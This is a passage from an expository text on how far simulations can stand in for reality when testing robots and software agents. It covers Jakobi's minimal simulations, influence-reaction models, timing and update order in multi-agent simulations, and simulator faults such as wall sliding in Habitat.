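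- Actions that always succeed. "Forward" moves a simulated robot exactly one square. A real wheel slips, and after twenty moves the robot isn't where its program calculates it to be.

These are faults of careless simulations, and a programmer who knows about them can fix them. Brooks had fixed some himself in his 1986 simulation of Allen. The harder problem, as he argued in his case for physical testing, is that designers are bad at predicting which errors will matter.

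A physical test has a milder version of the same problem. Brooks admitted in 1991 that a researcher can simplify a real room to suit the robot, and that this can be very hard to detect. His laboratory had recently built an artificial lunar surface for testing small legged rovers. This was sensible because debugging them on the Moon was impractical, but the surface was still a stand-in for the place where the rovers were supposed to work. Simulations and test rooms both differ from the robot's final surroundings, and the designer needs to know which differences will affect the robot.

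### Thirty evolved controllers at three noise levels

Evolution on a physical robot was slow. Jakobi cites an experiment by Floreano and Mondada that took 65 hours to evolve a controller for moving around without collisions, at 39 minutes per generation. Somebody also has to keep the robot charged, return it to its starting point and repair it when it breaks.

In 1995 Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested how well controllers transferred from a careful simulation to a real robot. Their robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure light. To build the simulation, they measured how the real robot's wheels and sensors behaved and fitted equations to the results. The simulation included the distance from each sensor to the nearest object but ignored the height of objects.

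They evolved small neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a half-metre-square arena with four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a longer arena. They simulated each task with three levels of random noise in the sensors and motors: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all.

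Jakobi and colleagues then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10. The table gives the average score for each group of five.

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match in both tasks, but the scores are subjective. The researchers assigned them, presumably knowing which simulation each controller came from. The groups also overlap, and for obstacle avoidance every noise level produced at least one controller that scored 8. With only five runs per group, the averages are fairly weak evidence.

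Two of the failures are more informative, because the team could work out what had gone wrong.

A controller for avoiding obstacles evolved in a simulation without noise. There, it always turned exactly 90 degrees, which kept the robot on an endless circuit of the arena and earned a good score. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit. The network also did not respond to obstacles on one side, which had not mattered on the perfect circuit, and the real robot hit things.

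The opposite happened to a light-seeker that had evolved with double noise. Its network used one light sensor on each side to drive the wheel on the opposite side, and it grouped sensor readings into bands. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit and their readings fell in the lowest band, too weak to drive both wheels together. In simulation, the heavy noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 for correspondence, the lowest score of the thirty.

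Husbands and Harvey suggested in 1992 that extra noise might help by blurring a simulation's faults. The light-seeker shows how this can go wrong, since an evolved controller can come to depend on noise as easily as on a wall. The 1995 results seemed to favour measuring the robot carefully and copying its noise as well as its sensors.

The Khepera was a small, clean machine, probably far easier to simulate than most robots, but the team still had difficulty simulating how its infrared and light-sensing modes interfered with each other. They expected their approach to become less feasible quite quickly as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complicated ways. Maja Matarić, who had programmed Toto, and Dave Cliff raised a similar objection in 1996. According to Jakobi, they argued that an accurate simulation of a complex robot would run so slowly, or take so long to design, that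 it would save no time.

### Jakobi's two conditions

Jakobi answered by giving up on accuracy for most of the simulation. He first redefined success, so that a controller has crossed the reality gap if it reliably does its task on the real robot, even if it does so differently than in simulation. By this standard, a robot can succeed without the close match between simulated and real behaviour that the 1995 correspondence scores measured.

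He then pointed out that every simulation falls short in two ways. It leaves things out, and what it includes it models inaccurately. He used two terms to separate the parts that matter from the rest:

- The base set is the collection of robot-environment interactions that the simulation sets out to model, and that a controller may safely rely on. How the wheels respond to the motors could be one of them.
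- An implementation aspect is a feature of the simulation that has no counterpart in reality, but that a controller could come to rely on.

Implementation aspects arise because a simulation has to return a value for every sensor at every moment, even when the designer doesn't know what the value should be. In Jakobi's example, a sensor pointing in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. If the simulation always returns 7, a controller may evolve that responds only to 7, and it will fail on a real sensor that returns 4. The range from 0 to 13 belongs to the base set, and the constant value of 7 is an implementation aspect.

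A controller will transfer, Jakobi argued, if it meets two conditions:

1. It relies on the base set and on nothing else in the simulation. He calls such a controller base set exclusive.
2. It tolerates the differences between the simulation's version of the base set and the real one. He calls this base set robust.

These conditions are sufficient almost by definition. If a controller uses only things that are real, and can cope with the errors in how the simulation modelled them, nothing is left to make it fail. The hard part is getting evolution to produce such controllers, which Jakobi does by varying the simulation at random. The designer varies every implementation aspect so widely that no controller can gain by relying on it, and varies the base set enough to cover the likely errors in the model but not so much that no controller can cope.

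The simulation has to vary between trials. Noise that is present throughout every trial is a dependable feature of the simulated world, and the jittering light-seeker had come to rely on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this controller scores 100 in a trial with double noise and 10 in a trial with realistic noise, while another controller scores 80 in both. If every trial has double noise, the jittering controller scores higher. If the noise level changes from trial to trial and half the trials are realistic, it averages 55, below the other's 80. Jakobi scored each controller on its average over several trials, so changing the simulation between trials penalised controllers that worked in only one version.

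### A T-maze made from two corridors

Jakobi tested the method on a task that needs a little memory. A Khepera drives down a corridor and passes a light on one side. At the end it reaches a T-junction, where it has to turn towards the side the light was on.

His simulation contained no junction. One trial ran as follows:

1. The robot starts in a straight corridor, pointing roughly along it.
2. For part of the way, the light sensors on one side react as though a lamp were shining on them.
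3. After a preset distance, the program takes the robot out of the corridor, rotates it by 90 degrees and puts it in the middle of a second straight corridor, facing a wall.
4. The robot turns left or right. It scores points for distance travelled, plus a bonus of 100 if it goes the correct way.

The Khepera's infrared sensors have a range of only about 8 centimetres, and within that range the second corridor looks much like a T-junction, with a wall straight ahead and open space on both sides. The difference is behind the robot, where a real junction has the mouth of the corridor it has just left and the simulation has unbroken wall. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall useless by setting them to their maximum in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. A controller that used them would do well in some trials and badly in others.

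He treated several other details as implementation aspects and chose new values for them at the start of every trial:

| Detail | Range |
|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right |
| Width of each corridor | 13 to 23 cm |
| Robot's starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees off straight |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |

Which side the light is on is an unusual item on this list, because the robot has to respond to it. But the robot must not rely on the light always being on the left.

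The base set had only three members: how the robot moves when its motors run, how the infrared sensors respond to a straight wall, and how the light sensors respond to a bright light. Jakobi also varied the first two between trials. He added a constant error to the wheel speeds, so a robot set to drive straight would curve, and he changed the distances at which the infrared sensors began to respond and at which they responded most strongly.

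Jakobi's simulation program was about 300 lines long and used two small tables of numbers. It ignored momentum, and Jakobi chose one constant in the sensor model "fairly arbitrarily" rather than measuring it. Good controllers evolved in about four hours on a workstation, while the same trials on a physical robot would have taken more than 17 months.

He then loaded one of the evolved networks onto a real Khepera and ran it 60 times in a row in a real T-maze. He ran 20 trials at each of three corridor widths, 11, 18 and 23 centimetres, with the light on the left in half of them. The robot turned the correct way every time, even in the narrowest corridor, which was outside the range the network had evolved in and left the robot less than 3 centimetres on each side.

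Sixty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent, and all sixty came from a single network. Jakobi also didn't evolve controllers in the two-corridor simulation without the variation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the variation contributed. It does show that a very unrealistic simulation can still produce a controller that works.

### Better than evolving in the real room

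Jakobi's second experiment was a harder challenge for Brooks's side. It used the Sussex gantry robot, a camera hanging from a motorised frame that moved it around a black-walled arena as if it were a small wheeled robot. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers on this machine, with no simulation, to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Evolving them took about 36 hours. The controllers succeeded about 80 per cent of the time under the right lighting, but they failed if somebody opened the blinds. They failed completely when the team hung up a set of flashing lamps, nicknamed the disco lights.

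These controllers had come to rely on the laboratory's lighting, although they had evolved without any simulation. A real room also has accidental regularities, and evolution on a real robot will use them. Brooks could fairly answer that the team had not met his conditions, since he wanted his robots to keep working when the lighting changed. But to meet those conditions, the team would have had to vary the lighting on purpose, as Jakobi did in software.

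Nobody could predict a pixel's exact value under the disco lights. Jakobi built the simulation on a few facts that nearly always held. A pixel pointing at a black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one pointing at a white shape returned 14 or 15. He gave pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling arbitrary values from the full range, so that no controller could use them. For each trial, the program chose whether the exact values changed over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant.

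Jakobi immediately ran into the best-known problem with this kind of variation. The type of network that Harvey's team had used never evolved to do the task reliably in such an unpredictable simulation, so he had to switch to another type. Evolving the new type took about 12 hours and simulated the equivalent of more than three years of real trials. Under full disco lighting, the resulting controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. Of the five failures, one happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lights, and in three the robot ran out of time after failing to lock onto the triangle on its first spin.

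The network also changed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using a simulation. It still shows that a controller developed in a physical room is not necessarily more robust than one developed in a crude simulation.

### Faithful for which controller?

In both experiments, the simulation was faithful enough for some controllers and useless for others. The two-corridor program works for a robot that can sense only 8 centimetres. A robot with a camera would see a real junction from far down the first corridor, but in Jakobi's simulation it would see an endless corridor that suddenly turned into a wall. The simulation would fail even for a Khepera if its controller backed away from the junction to find the corridor it came from. No single figure can therefore measure how realistic a simulation is, because its fidelity depends on what the agent relies on.

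Roboticists now build much the same idea into their definitions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the loss that a particular controller suffers. In symbols:

`performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|`

Here *π* is the controller, and *J* is its expected total reward in each environment. Their reality gap is the difference in how the two environments respond and in what the sensors detect there. The performance gap also depends on *π*, so two controllers developed in the same simulator can have very different performance gaps. Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of the real world neither practical nor necessary, because a controller can be robust to the differences.

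A small performance gap between simulation and reality isn't enough, however, because a robot that never moves does equally badly in both and so has a gap of zero. Jakobi's criterion excludes this case by requiring the real robot to do the task reliably.

On this account, Brooks's warning about hidden reliance still holds, but it applies to physical tests as well as simulated ones. Shakey's paint, the blinds at Sussex and the doubled noise of 1995 were all test features that a controller relied on and that would later be absent. A designer can look for such features by varying the test at random. If changing the colour of the simulated walls changes what the robot does, the controller relies on the colour. Many teams now routinely randomise their simulators during training.

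### Choosing the base set

The designer still has to choose the base set. Before writing any code for the T-maze, Jakobi had worked out that a robot could solve it by sensing a wall ahead and space on both sides. Brooks had considered this kind of choice the hard part of intelligence, and Jakobi's method leaves much of it to the designer.

Jakobi's method makes some of the designer's mistakes easier to detect. If the base set is too small for the task, no reliable controller evolves, and the designer finds out before testing on a robot. But if the designer overlooks an implementation aspect and leaves it constant, a controller can come to rely on it, and the failure appears only on the real robot. Jakobi says identifying these aspects is the hardest part of making them unreliable, because they are often subtle by-products of the programming. The base set can also be wrong. If one wall of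 the real maze were covered in a material that hardly reflected infrared, the assumption that walls produce a reading would be false there, and varying the corridor width in simulation would not have prepared the robot for it.

Another drawback of Jakobi's minimal simulations is that evolution can only use the features he put in, whereas in the real world it can find a strategy based on a feature nobody thought of. This limit matters little to a team that wants a robot to do one job, and it might even be a safeguard. It matters more to someone who hopes, as Brooks did, that unplanned abilities will emerge from contact with a rich world.

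Jakobi argued that his method would scale better than Matarić and Cliff feared, because how demanding a simulation is depends on the complexity of the base set, not on that of the robot or its behaviour. He imagined a long maze with many junctions, and a row of lights in the first corridor that signalled every turn. A robot would need much more memory to solve it, but the simulation could use the same corridor model. He didn't run this experiment, but he did report that a minimal simulation had produced controllers that made an eight-legged robot walk and avoid obstacles.

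The argument helps less when the task itself depends on complicated physics. Picking things up is the standard example. When a hand grips an object, the materials deform, friction changes with speed, and the surfaces can stick, slip or separate. To save computing time, simulators usually replace all this with a few contact points and simple springs, which Aljalbout and colleagues say can make grasps unstable for no physical reason. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms, finds that better models of the robot can often remove mismatches in its shape and joints, but that current simulators capture friction, contact and deformation only partially. The simulated movements may look right but differ from what a real arm would do.

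Jakobi could scramble the readings from the wall behind his robot because the robot didn't need them. A robot hand needs friction to hold a cup, so friction has to be in the base set. The designer can vary the friction coefficient between trials, but that covers only errors in its value. If the simulator doesn't model how a wet cup slips, catches and slips again, the robot won't encounter that in any trial, whatever coefficient the designer uses.

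## How a simulated environment should handle perception, action and time

Jakobi's conditions apply to one controller at a time, and he had to know a lot about what his controllers would use. Situatedness, the weaker requirement that agent theorists kept, leads to more general standards for a simulator. A situated agent perceives and acts while its surroundings keep changing. A simulator has to reproduce the agent's percepts, the effects of its actions and the changes around it correctly, whether the agent is a mail program or a robot.

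### Percepts instead of states

In Wooldridge's model, the function `see` gives an agent percepts, never the state of its environment. A simulator that gives the agent the state provides information the real environment would not, which was one of Brooks's complaints about simulated robots.

The model suggests a test. A simulation is adequate for an agent if, after every possible history of percepts and actions, it produces each next percept with the same probability as the real environment. In symbols:

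`P_sim(p | h) = P_real(p | h)`

Here *h* is any history and *p* is any percept that could follow it. The history can be empty, so the agent's first percept has to match too.

This test is an inference from Wooldridge's definitions, not his own proposal, and it departs from them in two ways. He called two agents equivalent if they produce the same histories in an environment, whereas the test compares two environments as one agent experiences them. He also described the possible results of an action as a set, without the probabilities that the test requires. A heater that fails 1% of the time and one that fails half the time both lead to the set {cold, OK}, but an agent that learned from the second would call a repairman too readily when using the first.

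The test works because the agent has only its percepts, its memory and perhaps some randomness of its own to act on. The probability of a short run is a product:

`P(p₀, a₀, p₁) = P(p₀) × P(a₀ | p₀) × P(p₁ | p₀, a₀)`

The environment determines the first and last factors, and the test makes those equal in simulation and reality. The middle factor is the agent's choice, which is the same in both because the agent is the same. Further steps add only factors of these two kinds, so a run of any length is equally likely in both.

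The states that produce the percepts can be completely different from those in the real environment. A simulated room for Wooldridge's thermostat can leave out the Prime Minister, because the thermostat senses only temperature. But if a lamp under the real thermostat causes a false reading, the simulation has to reproduce that reading. The percepts also have to respond correctly to the agent's actions. A film from a real robot's camera matches reality only for the series of movements that the robot made. If an agent watching the film decides to turn left, the film continues unchanged.

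Besides giving the agent the right percepts, a simulator has to keep track of any part of the state that the experimenter wants to score. Suppose a software agent e-mails a customer's records to the wrong address and nobody ever replies. A simulator that discards outgoing mail would still give the agent the right percepts, but an experimenter using it to count leaks would find none.

For a particular task, the test is stricter than necessary. Jakobi's T-maze simulation would fail it badly, yet it produced a controller that worked in the real maze. The test requires a match even after histories an agent would never produce, and in details the agent ignores. Jakobi used a base set to leave these out. This is reasonable for a finished controller, but riskier for an agent still learning, because it may start to use a detail it previously ignored.

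A tester can't check the full test by trying every history either, because with 10 percepts and 4 actions there are about 10,000 trillion histories of ten steps. The tester can only sample them, preferably including some that a sensible agent would avoid.

Having a body makes the test harder to pass, even though the test doesn't mention one. A collision can knock a robot's camera out of line, so that the same room produces different pictures. Wooldridge's `see` is a fixed function of the environment's state, so that state has to include the camera's angle, along with the battery charge and the wear on the wheels. Brooks would want the simulation to include all of these, and he would doubt that its designer had thought of every such detail.

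### What an agent attempts and what happens

Wooldridge also points out that an agent has at best partial control over its environment, so the same action can have different effects in circumstances that look identical. Many simulators nevertheless let each agent's action change the world directly, much as a STRIPS operator changed Shakey's model. For example, when an agent decides to open a door, the program replaces "closed" with "open".

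Simulation errors arise when two agents act on the same thing at once. Michel (2007), in *Le modèle IRM4S, de l'utilisation des notions d'influence et de réaction*, gives the example of two football robots that kick one ball at the same moment. Each robot's action puts the ball in a different place, and the simulator typically keeps one position, often at random, and discards the other, although a real ball would go to neither. If the program runs the robots in turn instead, the second one kicks at a ball that has already moved.

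Jacques Ferber and Jean-Pierre Müller had proposed a solution in 1996. In their model, an agent produces only an influence, which is what it attempts, and the environment works out what happens from all the influences together. Michel adapted the model for simulation and called his version IRM4S. It divides each time step into two phases:

Phase 1: `γ′ = Influence(σ, γ)`

Phase 2: `(σ_next, γ_next) = Reaction(σ, γ′)`

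*σ* (sigma) is the state of the world, such as where the robots are and which doors are open. *γ* (gamma) is the influences already acting on it, such as the motion of a rolling ball. *γ′* is *γ* plus everything the agents attempt during this step and everything the environment does by itself, such as friction. The reaction combines *σ* and *γ′* into the next state, `σ_next`, and the next set of continuing influences, `γ_next`, and the clock moves forward by one step.

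In Michel's example, one robot kicks forward and to the right with a force of (1, 1), and the other kicks forward and to the left with a force of (−1, 1).

| Phase | What happens | Influences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both robots stand at a motionless ball | None |
| Influence | Both robots kick | Kicks of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) |
| Reaction | The sideways forces cancel and the forward forces add | Ball moving at (0, 2) |
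| Influence | The environment adds friction | Ball moving at (0, 2), slowing by (0, −0.5) |
| Reaction | The ball has moved forward and slowed down | Ball moving at (0, 1.5) |

The way a simulator combines actions can determine whether an object moves at all, not just its direction. Suppose a crate moves only if the total push on it exceeds 80 newtons, and two robots push it the same way with 50 newtons each. If the simulator processes the robots one at a time, each push is too weak and the crate never moves. If it collects both influences before computing the reaction, they add up to 100 newtons and the crate slides. Robots trained in the first simulator would learn that helping each other is useless.

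Ferber and Müller's original equations ran in the opposite order, `σ′ = React(σ, γ)` and then `γ′ = Exec(σ′, γ)`, where `Exec` produces the new influences. Michel objected that this left a well-defined world state between the two functions, so some moments of the simulation were for computing reactions and others for producing influences. That makes it hard to place these moments on a consistent time scale. In IRM4S, the state is undefined between the phases, and only complete steps count as time.

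Michel also changed what agents perceive. In the 1996 model they perceived only influences, so an agent could not directly see that a door was closed. Michel's agents can perceive both the state and the influences, so they can see, for instance, that a ball is rolling without comparing its position at two times.

The model also prevents one agent from making another's decisions. In some artificial-life programs, an agent reproduces by finding a partner, subtracting life points from it and creating the offspring, whether or not the partner has chosen to mate. In a predator-and-prey example, Michel has each animal produce its own influence, and the reaction creates a new animal only if two prey have chosen each other. He claims only that the program now matches the idea of autonomous agents, not that its results are more realistic.

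Michel separates each agent's mind from its body. Only the agent can update its memory, but its position and life points belong to the environment, whose reaction can change them. Similarly, a software agent may have its own memory, but the operating system controls its permissions and can stop it at any moment.

The hardest part is writing the reaction, and Michel gives no general method for it because influences combine differently in football, speech and reproduction. Since most influences are local, he suggests dividing the world into areas and computing the reaction separately in each, although some influences, such as gravity, reach everywhere. In a software environment, the reaction has to follow the rule the real system uses, which often isn't to add influences together. If two programs save different versions of a file, for example, the system may keep the later version, lock out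 one of the programs or report a conflict.

### A clock that runs while the agent thinks

IRM4S treats an agent's decision as instantaneous, and in Wooldridge's model the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes. Real environments change while the agent deliberates, and as Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) observed, the longer it deliberates, the more likely those changes are to undermine the assumptions behind its deliberation.

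In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a grid world of tiles and vanishing holes, to study this problem. An experimenter can set how quickly the holes come and go, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans.

Suppose a hole is 10 squares away and will last for 12 ticks of the world's clock. Each move takes one tick, and making a plan takes four. An agent that plans and then moves arrives at tick 14, after the hole has disappeared. If the simulator pauses the world during planning, the same agent arrives at tick 10 and scores.

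Pausing also distorts comparisons between agents. An agent that makes a new plan before every move needs 50 ticks to reach a hole ten squares away, and one that plans once needs 14. If the world pauses while they plan, both need 10, so constant replanning adds no time.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold agents, which kept to their plans, with cautious ones. The comparison required deliberation to take up time in the simulation. They used a version of Tileworld without tiles, in which an agent scored by reaching holes. They controlled how fast the world changed through the ratio between its clock and the agent's, and measured effectiveness as the fraction of the possible score that the agent earned. As the world sped up, the advantage tended to shift from the bold agents to the cautious ones. Later Tileworld experiments replicated and extended these results.

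The best design for an agent depends on how fast it thinks relative to its world, so a simulator that gets this ratio wrong can favour an agent that would do worse in actual use. If the simulator runs in real time, moving it to a faster computer changes the ratio, and running another program on the same machine can change it too. Advancing the simulated clock by a fixed number of ticks for each piece of deliberation makes the experiment repeatable, but the designer then has to work out how long that deliberation would take in actual use.

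The percept test can also cover time if each percept includes when it arrives and each action includes how long the agent took to decide. A simulated web page that loads instantly would then fail the test if the real page takes three seconds, even if all its text is correct.

### The order of updates

When a simulation has several agents, the order in which they run also matters. If the program runs them one after another in a fixed order, the last agent in each round perceives a world that all the others have already changed. Michel lists this among the biases that a simulation can introduce by accident. In *From Reactive Multi-Agents Models to Cellular Automata*, Spicher, Fatès and Simonin recommend updating all the agents simultaneously so that there is "no execution bias".

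But simultaneous updating is also an assumption about the world, and it can determine the result. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Martin Nowak and Robert May used in 1992, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate. A defector gets *b* points against a cooperator, where *b* is more than 1, and every other payoff is 0. A player therefore never scores less by defecting, but two defectors score less than two cooperators.

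Nowak and May put the players on a square grid. In each generation, every player played its neighbours and itself, and then all players simultaneously copied the highest scorer nearby. The players had no memory, yet cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely, in constantly changing patterns. For some values of *b*, the proportion of cooperators settled at the same figure regardless of the starting arrangement. Other researchers took this as evidence that living in fixed territories helps cooperation evolve.

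In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance reran Nowak and May's game and changed only the timing of players' updates. Both versions started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of players. With simultaneous updates, they reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, which was still going at generation 217. When at most one randomly chosen player updated at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

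A simple example shows why the order of updates matters so much. Suppose *b* is 1.9 and a long, straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator on the border plays itself, five other cooperators and three defectors, and scores 6. A defector on the border plays only three cooperators and scores 5.7. With simultaneous updates, all the defectors along the border copy a cooperator at once, so the border moves one row into their territory and stays straight.

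If the players update one at a time, a single defector switches to cooperating first. The defectors on either side of it now meet four cooperators and score 7.6 each, while no cooperator nearby scores more than 7, so the player that switched goes back to defecting at its next turn. A defector at a corner of its group meets five cooperators and scores 9.5, more than any cooperator can earn, so the defectors keep spreading from the corners.

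Huberman and Glance argued that few real societies have a global clock that makes everyone act at the same instant. They also tried updating players one at a time with out-of-date scores. Cooperation returned, and its final level was higher when the delay was longer. Delays in information can therefore matter as much as the order of moves, which is another reason to include time in the percept test.

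Their result overturned the claim that simulations with simultaneous updates had shown something general about territory and cooperation, but it didn't settle whether territory helps cooperation. Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that their essential results "remain valid" in continuous time, with irregularly placed players, and with a winner chosen partly by chance. Grilo and Correia later complained in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that the evidence from Nowak's group was pictures of the grid, which made the effect of the update order hard to measure.

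Grilo and Correia ran a much larger comparison in 2008, with 2,500 players on eight kinds of network. In each step, each player updated with a set probability, which ranged from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, where all players update at once. They also varied how strictly players copied the most successful neighbour. The chance of copying a strategy depended on the payoffs of the players using it, raised to a power *d*. Given a choice between a cooperator with a payoff of 0.8 and a defector with a payoff of 1, a player has a 44 per cent chance of copying the cooperator when *d* is 1, about 10 per cent when *d* is 10, and zero when *d* is infinite.

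They ran 30 simulations for each of 7,040 combinations of settings. Updating only some players at a time usually produced more cooperation than updating everyone, the opposite of what Huberman and Glance had found. The exceptions were at high values of *d*, where players almost always copied the best neighbour, the only rule Huberman and Glance had tested. Whether players updated at random or on a regular schedule made very little difference.

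In a different game, called the snowdrift game, the timing of updates can determine whether living on a grid raises or lowers cooperation. Two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, but would prefer the other to do the work. EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, reports that when all players updated simultaneously, those on a grid cooperated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent in a freely mixing population under the same conditions. When players updated at different times, living on a grid increased cooperation.

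No order of updating is right for every simulation. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* treats simultaneous updates as a model of species whose generations don't overlap, and one-at-a-time updates as a model of species whose generations do. By that standard, simultaneous updates would suit annual plants and one-at-a-time updates would suit people. Grilo and Correia think strict one-at-a-time updating is as artificial as simultaneous updating, because real decisions take time and overlap. IRM4S can represent this overlap because an influence can last several steps and combine with one that started later.

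If the designer doesn't know the real order, it makes sense to run the simulation with several orders. A result that holds under all of them is safer to apply outside the simulator, much as Jakobi's controllers were after he varied the corridors.

### The environment as a component in its own right

Many multi-agent programs spread the handling of perception, action and time across different parts of the code. An agent's own code may work out what it can see, while the main loop decides which agent moves first and the collision rules are scattered among the agents. Danny Weyns, Andrea Omicini and James Odell argued in 2007 that designers should treat the environment as a separate component with its own responsibilities. It should control what agents can perceive and reach, maintain processes that run independently of the agents, and enforce the rules on how agents interact.

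Michel similarly argues that no agent should be able to change its environment directly. An agent is supposed to have only a local and incomplete view, even if a programmer could give it access to all the data in the simulation, so it can't know enough to calculate the result of its own action.

This arrangement lets a developer replace the simulated environment with the real one without rewriting the agents, and compare the two by sending both the same actions. It also keeps the update order in one place, where a reader can find it and an experimenter can change it. If the rules had been spread among the agents, Huberman and Glance might have had to edit every agent to make their one change.

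Weyns, Omicini and Odell were mainly concerned with building multi-agent systems, where the environment can be part of the solution. Steels's rock-collecting vehicles, for example, could coordinate without communicating directly because they dropped radioactive crumbs on the ground. An engineer who controls the environment is free to add a feature like that, but someone simulating an existing place is not. A well-organised environment component makes it easy to add conveniences that the real place lacks, such as a message that always arrives or a file that never changes while the agent is reading it.

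## How well today's simulators stand in for real rooms, websites and people

Nobody can compare a simulator with reality over every possible history, so researchers usually run the same agents in both and compare the scores. When the scores differ, researchers can often trace the difference to one feature of the environment that the simulator omits or gets wrong.

### Training across many simulators

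A common way to prepare a robot for the real world is domain randomisation, which means training it in many versions of a simulator with randomly varied settings, such as lighting, wall colour, floor friction and the delay between a command and the movement. Josh Tobin and colleagues used this method in 2017 to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. In 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues used it to train walking controllers for a four-legged robot, which worked well on the real machine.

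In symbols, training looks for the controller *π* with the highest value of:

`E_θ[ J_θ(π) ]`

Here *θ* (theta) is one complete set of settings, and `J_θ(π)` is the controller's expected total reward in a simulator with those settings. `E_θ` is the average over the range of settings the designer chose. A controller that runs well on one kind of floor but falls over on the others gets a low average.

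Jakobi's 1997 method was nearly the same, except that he chose in advance the few features his robot could use and randomised the rest. Teams that randomise a modern simulator tend to start from the settings it offers and pick a plausible range for each, hoping that the real conditions fall within it. If the range is too wide, the robot may learn nothing, or it may become too cautious and take short, slow steps on every floor because a few simulated floors were icy.

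### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found a fault of this kind while studying whether a simulator ranks controllers in the right order. A team choosing between nine designs can still use a simulator that overestimates how well all of them perform, as long as the best design in simulation is also the best on the robot.

A robot had to drive to a point in a room and stop within 20 centimetres of it, using a camera and a reading of its own position. Researchers scanned a laboratory of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator then used for a navigation competition. They ran each of nine neural-network controllers 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the simulated one. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones less than a minute.

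Each controller therefore had one success rate in simulation and another in reality. Kadian and colleagues graded the simulator by the correlation between the two rates across the nine controllers. A correlation of 1 would mean the real rates rose in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 would mean there was no linear relationship between them.

With the competition's settings, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in the real room was 0.18. Nearly every controller succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success rates in the real room varied widely. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

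Much of the trouble came from collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot's bumper made it stop. Controllers had learned to use the slide to get around corners. The program also overstated how well this worked, because it measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish. Some of those lines passed through walls, so a robot could score as if it had taken a route shorter than the shortest one possible. Many simulators and game engines included sliding because it makes movement smoother for a person steering a character.

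The team then tried the simulator with and without sliding, at eleven levels of motor noise. It matched reality best with no sliding and no noise. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for short routes, with 5 pairs still in the wrong order. The noise result is odd, since every real robot has some motor noise. The noise model came from other people's measurements of the same type of robot and may not have suited this one.

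Kadian and colleagues write that controllers which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own results are less severe. The table shows the short-route score, from 0 to 1, for the three controllers trained with sliding and for the controller that did best on the real robot.

| Controller | Real room | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained with sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
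| Depth estimated from colour, trained with sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The three robots that trained with sliding averaged 0.61 in the real room, and the six that trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also differed in motor noise during training, so these scores don't show that sliding is harmless, though they suggest it distorted the measurement of the robots' performance more than it harmed the performance itself.

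The improved correlations are probably somewhat inflated too, because the team chose the settings that best fitted nine controllers in one room and then reported the fit for those same controllers in that room. The correlation was also sensitive to small changes in the scan. Deleting 5 per cent of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces lowered it by 23 per cent.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with robot hands and arms. It compared real results on four tasks with results from a general-purpose simulated benchmark and found a correlation of −0.475, meaning that systems that did better in the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. When the researchers built a simulation to match their actual set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

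*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that Habitat still allows sliding by default. Researchers commonly switch it off, but the paper confirms, from a run of the published code for one method, FGPrompt, that the method trained and tested its robot with sliding on.

### Video models as test environments

Scanning one room is quick, but a simulator also needs a physical model of everything the robot may touch, and cloth, liquids and hands are hard to model. Several groups have therefore started using video generators as simulators. A video generator has learned what usually happens next from an enormous number of recordings, and has no equations for friction or collisions.

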